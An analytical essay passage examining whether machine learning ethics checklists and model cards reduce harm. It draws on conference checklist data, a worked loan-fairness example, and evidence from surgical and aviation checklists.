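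Unchecked text does get through review. ACL found that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that doesn't exist, even after reviewers had caught many others. A claim to have considered the risks to minority speakers is almost impossible to disprove, unlike a reference, which anyone can look up. No one has published a count of how many authors let a model write their checklists.

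Answers that can be checked against evidence outside the form are useful no matter who wrote them. One example is whether an ethics board approved a study. Similarly, a reviewer at a bank who wants to know whether a team compared error rates should ask for the table of results and the code that produced it.

### What compulsion buys

Model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, give some idea of what people fill in when they don't have to. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards by Liang and colleagues, found that few developers completed the section on limitations, although those who did often wrote a lot. The average was 161 words among the 1,000 most popular models. Most sections were also becoming emptier.

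Documentation is no more complete in newer counts. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the same site. It found a licence for 73% of them and the training datasets for 39%, but technical limitations for only 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. It also reports that no model had any information on ethical considerations or intended use, which is hard to believe and probably due to a fault in the software that extracted the data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers only 100 cards. Over 90% of them included the model's design, test scores and computing needs. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but seldom in depth.

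| Form | What the rules require | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model cards, 2026 | Nothing on these topics | 17% gave limitations, 10% assessed safety risks |
| ACL 2023 checklist | A completed form | 93% of accepted papers had one that wasn't missing or blank |
| EMNLP 2025 checklist, question on risks | An answer, but not a discussion of risks | Nearly all answered, 47% with "yes" |

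Making a checklist compulsory gets most authors to fill it in. Of the 1,975 papers from ACL 2023, 34 had no checklist and 114 had a blank one. Until February 2024, ACL Rolling Review took the checklist as a separate PDF, which is easy to leave blank. Since then, authors have answered it inside the submission form. A company could similarly get nearly full completion by building its checklist into the software it uses to release products.

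The comparison is less informative about how much thought people give their answers. Many of the models on Hugging Face are hobby projects or small variations on other people's work, while researchers with accepted papers are used to describing what they did. Part of the gap in the table would probably remain even if the conferences made their checklist voluntary.

A fairer comparison is between the questions on limitations and risks, because every ACL author has to answer both. Authors answered "yes" on limitations far more often than on risks. Limitations are easier to write about, since every study has some. But a paper without a Limitations section also faces desk rejection, whereas a paper that never mentions risks doesn't. Authors seem to do mostly what the conference enforces, which for risks is only answering the checklist question.

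This is close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, because the forms are complete but little work supports some of the answers. That isn't true of every item, though. Nearly half of authors pointed to a discussion of risks, and some of those discussions are presumably serious.

Compulsion can also change a paper's content if someone has the power to demand revisions. At ACL 2023, reviewers raised ethical concerns about 218 of the 4,864 submissions, and the conference sent 69 of them to an ethics committee. The committee passed 20 and set conditions for 43. Most of those 43 were rejected on technical grounds, but 16 were accepted on condition that their authors addressed the ethical problem. The authors revised all 16, and a senior chair checked each one before publication. Only one submission to the conference was rejected because of the ethics review. Rogers and colleagues don't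 report how often a checklist answer, rather than the paper itself, alerted the reviewer.

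## Whether a completed checklist means less harm

No published study appears to link an ethics checklist for machine learning to measured harm from a system in use. Research conferences have thousands of completed checklists, but nobody seems to have followed the papers to see whether systems built from that research hurt fewer people. Nobody seems to have done this for checklists used in companies either.

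Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, looked at how people evaluate such tools in general. In late 2022 they compiled a list of 243 tools, removed those that were obsolete, too abstract or otherwise unsuitable, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. They then read 37 publications about the chosen tools. Most evaluators had tested how easy a tool was to use. Evaluators typically ran workshops or interviews with a few participants, often recruited through their own contacts.

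Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which using a tool causes the desired outcome in a given setting. Two reported on "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. Another claimed that a workshop guide affected society by helping people explore ethical questions. The fourth only acknowledged that usability tests miss part of what makes a project succeed.

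A checklist that is easy to use may even be less effective for that reason. If the bank's team can complete ETHICS.md in ten minutes without disrupting anyone's work, users will probably rate it highly, but a checklist that changed the loan model would almost certainly disrupt somebody's work. Berman and colleagues make a similar point about designing tools to fit existing routines, when the tools exist because those routines aren't good enough.

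They did not choose the 27 tools to be representative and classed none as a checklist, so four in 37 isn't a reliable rate for the whole field. Companies may also have unpublished evaluations. Newer research hasn't filled the gap. The 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected up to August 2025 are about practitioners and their work, not the people their systems affect. In the best of the experiments on prompts, the researchers measured the fairness of finished models, but no bank or housing agency used those models. So the evidence goes no further than the fourth of the five steps, the decision to change a system.

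A team can answer every question on an ethics checklist honestly and still release a harmful system. Careless answers are therefore only one reason that a completed checklist may not mean less harm.

### Equal error rates and unequal defaults

Suppose the bank's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 would repay a loan, but in group B only 200 would, perhaps because people in that group have less secure jobs. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't.

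| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved, and repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, and default | 50 | 80 |
| All approved | 450 | 240 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 11% | 33% |

Deon's fairness item, D.2, gives testing for "disparate error rates" as an example. The analyst runs this test, finds identical error rates, and ticks the box. Yet an approved borrower in group B is three times as likely to default as one in group A, and someone who defaults can lose their savings, their good credit or their home.

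The difference follows from the numbers of people who would repay. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t is the share of those people whom the model approves, and f is the share of the others whom it approves, then

share of approved borrowers who default = f(1 − p) ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)]

The default rate among approved applicants is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11%, for group A and 0.08 ÷ 0.24, or 33%, for group B. If t and f are the same in both groups but p is different, the default rates will differ unless the model never approves anyone who would default.

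The team could try to equalise the default rates instead. To lower group B's rate to 11% while still approving the 160 people who would repay, the model could approve only 20 who wouldn't. That is 2.5% of the people in group B who wouldn't repay, compared with 10% in group A, so the error rates would no longer match. The team would also need a much more accurate model for group B. If it can't build one, it can set a stricter cutoff for group B, but that would probably also turn away some of the 160 people who would repay.

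Equal approval rates would cause even more trouble. If the bank approved 450 people in group B, at least 250 would default, because only 200 people in the group would repay.

Item D.2 doesn't specify which of these measures matters. Even the term "error rates" is ambiguous, because the 33% is also an error rate, the false discovery rate that Dong and colleagues used to score fairness. Deon's next item, D.3, prompts analysts to consider additional metrics, so a conscientious analyst might calculate all three comparisons. She would then have three different answers and no rule for choosing among them.

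The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the applicant. The model wrongly rejects 100 people in group A and 40 in group B, and it approves loans for 50 people in group A and 80 in group B who then default. If a wrongful rejection does harm r and a default does harm d, the total harm is 100r + 50d in group A and 40r + 80d in group B. Group B suffers more if a default is more than twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, and group A suffers more if it is less than twice as bad. The analyst can't find r and d in her data, so somebody has to judge them, preferably after talking to people who have been refused a loan and people who have defaulted on one.

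In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who were not charged with new crimes, the software had labelled Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both measures of fairness were defensible, and Northpointe could have truthfully ticked a checklist question about whether it had tested for fairness.

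The bank has no repayment records for rejected applicants, so it can only estimate the error rates that Deon uses as an example. The default rates of 11% and 33%, however, will eventually appear in its own accounts. A better checklist item would require the team to write down which measures it compared, which one it put first and who agreed to that. This wouldn't guarantee a good choice, but it would let someone outside the team see that a choice had been made.

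### Harms that are not on the list

A team that answers all 21 questions correctly may still cause a harm that none of them covers. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for its chatbot. Some said the work had traumatised them. DrivenData's current Deon checklist covers the people whose data a team collects and the people its model affects, but not the pay or working conditions of those who label the data. There is no sign that OpenAI used Deon, but a team in its position could have truthfully completed the checklist.

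Adding an item would fix this gap, but DrivenData waits for a published case of harm before adding one, so its list will usually lag behind new harms. That delay is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping out speculative items, as long as teams don't treat the list as complete.

Who writes a checklist also affects what it covers. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which AI practitioners tended to favour fairness, while members of the public were more likely to put safety and privacy first. A checklist written only by practitioners could therefore give little space to the concerns of the people an AI system affects.

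### Building on another company's model

Many teams don't train the model they release, so they can't answer some checklist questions. One of Deon's items covers whether the team has examined the data for bias. If the bank bought its loan model from a supplier that keeps the training data secret, the analyst can only write that she doesn't know, or pass on what the supplier told her. Deon has no item on whether a team depends on someone else's model, or on what to do if the supplier won't answer.

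Hospitals have had this problem with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes patient-record software, included the model in its products, and hundreds of US hospitals used it although Epic had published little about how well it worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of about 27,700 patients. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and was much worse at telling patients with sepsis from those without it than Epic's figures had suggested.

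The study did not count deaths, and doctors may have spotted many of the missed patients unaided. But a hospital relying on Epic's figures could have sincerely reported that the model performed well and been wrong. A hospital can avoid this mistake by testing a bought model on its own records, as the Michigan researchers did. This is harder for a team whose product uses a large language model over the internet, because the supplier may replace the model after the team has tested it. A checklist answer that was true at the time could then become false even if the team has changed nothing.

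### Finding a problem and releasing anyway

A team may also answer the checklist correctly, find the problem, and have no power to act on it. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google's responsible AI reviewers had submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard, the company's new chatbot, wasn't ready because it could cause harm. According to two of Bloomberg's sources, the group's head overruled the reviewers. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

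On either account, the reviewers put the risks in writing, and Google released the product in March 2023. The reviewers could not have stopped the launch themselves, though others at Google could have. The managers' decision may have been reasonable, since the experimental label and extra safeguards probably prevented some harm. Still, the thoroughness of the evaluation doesn't show how much harm the chatbot did.

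Deon's item E.3 covers the technical means of switching off a model but not who may decide to use them. The bank's analyst might know how to take the loan model offline but lose her job if she did it.

A law against discrimination doesn't necessarily give practitioners more power. Deng and colleagues report that in regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave systematic support or assigned people with the skills to do it.

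### What happened to patients

Loukides, Mason and Patil were inspired by surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications with and without a checklist. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they are operating on, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the needles and sponges.

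In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and Canada. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, until each patient went home or 30 days had passed. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

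The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. Teams carried out every step that applied for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards. They counted the sponges in about 95% of operations, up from 85%.

At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist is a plausible cause of both changes. Another hospital, in a rich country, carried out all six steps for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped teams there work together, or perhaps something unrelated to the checklist improved.

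Haynes and colleagues couldn't rule out the second explanation, because they had no comparison hospitals without the checklist. They thought outcomes were unlikely to improve so much in under a year for other reasons. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study, although results didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room.

### The roll-out in Ontario

Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist, and a provincial policy pushed all hospitals in Ontario to do so. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

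The checklist may still have helped. The results for deaths were compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, and a fall of a fifth would save many lives across a province. But the study makes a halving of deaths like the one in 2009 very unlikely.

The two studies conflict less on deaths than their main results suggest. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could easily have been chance. The significant fall was in the four poorer hospitals, where the rate had been 2.1%. Hospitals in Ontario started with a lower death rate and probably already carried out more of the steps. The conflict over complications is harder to explain, since these fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the richer hospitals in 2009. It may be partly due to how researchers counted complications. Haynes and colleagues had a trained,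 full-time data collector at each site, whereas Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which tend to miss complications.

The other possible explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the Harvard surgeon Lucian Leape doubted the hospitals' own reports of near-perfect compliance. A reply published by Longwoods also objected to the study's method and conclusions. Some of its writers had helped run the 2009 study or introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew the subject well but had a stake in the answer.

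Haynes and colleagues required each hospital to provide a local project leader and its administration's support. Three of the hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. A hospital that was only told to use the checklist might have done none of this. The 2009 study therefore tested a checklist with organisational backing, and it can't show how much the checklist would have achieved without that support.

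### A randomised roll-out in Norway

In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist a few weeks apart, in an order decided by drawing lots, and those still waiting to start served as a comparison.

Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. These rates are higher than in the other studies because the researchers included minor complications. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

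The 11.5% covers only the operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist, which were 2,263 (73%) of the 3,083 operations after the roll-out. Staff used part of the checklist in 613 of the others and none of it in 207. Across all 3,083 operations, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The 8.4-point figure could be misleading, because teams may find it easier to complete a checklist when an operation is going well. The 7.5-point fall is still large, and it is a better estimate of what a hospital gains by introducing the checklist.

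These figures imply that about 15% of the 820 incomplete cases had complications, a lower rate than before the checklist but higher than with full use. Partial use may have helped a little, or care may have been improving anyway. The mix of operations also changed, with orthopaedic surgery rising from 33% of cases before the checklist to 55% of those with full use. The effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this change and for the passage of time, but they had only five specialties to randomise, so it is hard to be sure the adjustment was sufficient.

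In *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later examined how the checklist might have worked, using data from 3,702 operations at one of the two hospitals. With all three parts of the checklist in use, the share of patients who had antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the share with a warming blanket rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

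These two changes in care seem too small to explain the whole fall. Even if every infection before the checklist had been in a patient without timely antibiotics, only about 16% of those patients would have had one (7.4 ÷ 45.5). Giving timely antibiotics to another 8.6% of all patients would therefore have prevented infections in at most 1.4% of patients, and the same calculation for blankets gives 0.8%. That leaves at least 1.6 of the 3.8 percentage points unexplained. Better teamwork might account for the rest, but so might differences between the patients. The cause matters to designers of ethics checklists because teamwork is the part of the surgical checklist that most resembles a discussion about fairness.

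### Forms on file and steps carried out

Hospitals can have a form for nearly every patient without staff having gone through the checklist. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found a mandatory checklist in 93% of patients' records, but only 22% of the forms were complete.

Teams skip the last part of the checklist most often. The same paper cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of 2%. The paper suggests that staff are unsure when to do the final part, because nothing in the patient's care marks the moment as clearly as the first cut marks the start of the operation. Machine learning teams have the same difficulty with items about monitoring a system after its release because, unlike deployment, checking whether a live model has become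 less fair has no obvious date.

In a Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues, the odds of death were less than half as high as before the checklist was introduced when staff completed it, but no lower when they left it incomplete. Emergencies could explain some of this difference, because surgeons rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death have less time for a checklist, and their patients are more likely to die whether or not they complete it. The randomised trial in Norway avoids most of this problem when the analysis includes all operations, regardless of whether the checklist was completed, as in the 7.5-point figure.

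Reviews of the surgical research are less favorable to checklists than its best-known study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) covers 25 studies, and its title fairly describes the results. One of the studies, of about 45,600 patients in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries. *Safety of surgery* (2024) assesses the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The meta-analyses agree that complications and deaths are lower with the checklist, but *Safety of surgery* rates confidence in them as "critically low".

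The surgical checklist probably prevents complications where staff go through it properly and the hospital supports it. The evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker, particularly in rich countries. Ontario's experience suggests that instructing hospitals to adopt the checklist may not achieve much.

### Pilots who see what they expect

Pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons, and they too skip items. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a report for NASA by Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, describes how airline crews did this. Some pilots ran several items together, or answered from memory before their colleague had read out the questions. Others looked at an instrument and saw the setting they expected, because it had been right on every previous flight.

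In 1988 a Delta Air Lines jet crashed on take-off from Dallas, killing 14 people. The crew had not extended the wing flaps, which the aircraft needed to climb. Yet the cockpit recorder had picked up the checklist item on flaps and the standard reply, which gave the correct setting, from a pilot whose own life depended on the answer being true.

The bank's analyst has much less at stake. If her first 30 models all passed the fairness test, she may only glance at the results for the 31st and think it passed even if it failed. Repetition makes a checklist quicker to complete but can make the answers less reliable.

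As a backup to the spoken reply, airliners have an alarm that sounds if the crew tries to take off with the flaps in the wrong position, though on the Delta flight it failed as well. The bank could add a similar safeguard by having its release software compare the groups' results and block a model that exceeds the agreed limit. The safeguard's usefulness would depend on the limit chosen. In the loan example, a limit on differences in error rates would not have blocked the model.

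### How far the comparison goes

Surgeons and machine learning teams can both file a completed checklist without having done the work, and both are more likely to skip items that have no natural pause point. Both may also need their organisation to change how it works before they can act on an item. For example, a hospital had to move its antibiotics to the operating room, and the bank may have to start collecting data on ethnicity.

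Some ethics items also closely resemble surgical ones because they have clear answers that hardly anyone would dispute, such as whether there is a date for deleting old customer data or whether the team can switch the model off. The surgical evidence gives some reason to expect that a checklist helps people remember such things.

A completed checklist is much weaker evidence about fairness. Surgeons broadly agree that a patient who needs antibiotics should get them before the first cut, and they had evidence that this prevents infections before anyone put it on a checklist. The bank's team has no such agreement about what to do. As in the loan example, it could carry out the fairness item perfectly and still use the wrong measure for the harm that matters most to its customers.

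Surgical results also come quickly. Most of the complications that researchers counted appeared within 30 days, in patients the hospital was already monitoring. A borrower may default three years after the bank approved the loan, for reasons such as divorce or a recession, and the people the bank wrongly rejected are even harder to follow. A loan team could therefore drop a useful step and see no sign of the mistake for years, whereas a surgical team may see the infections within weeks.

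Another difficulty is that there are few models to compare. Haynes and colleagues had nearly 7,700 operations to compare after less than a year, while a bank might release ten models in that time. Counting loan applicants instead wouldn't solve this, because everyone assessed by the same model is exposed to the same flaw. If a bank uses one model to assess 100,000 applicants, its effective sample size is closer to one than to 100,000.

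That concentration may also give ethics checklists an advantage. An analyst who catches a flaw in a lending model before release may protect everyone the model would assess that year, while a surgeon who catches a mistake usually protects one patient. If a checklist helped only one team in 50 fix a serious problem, it could still be worth an afternoon of every team's time.
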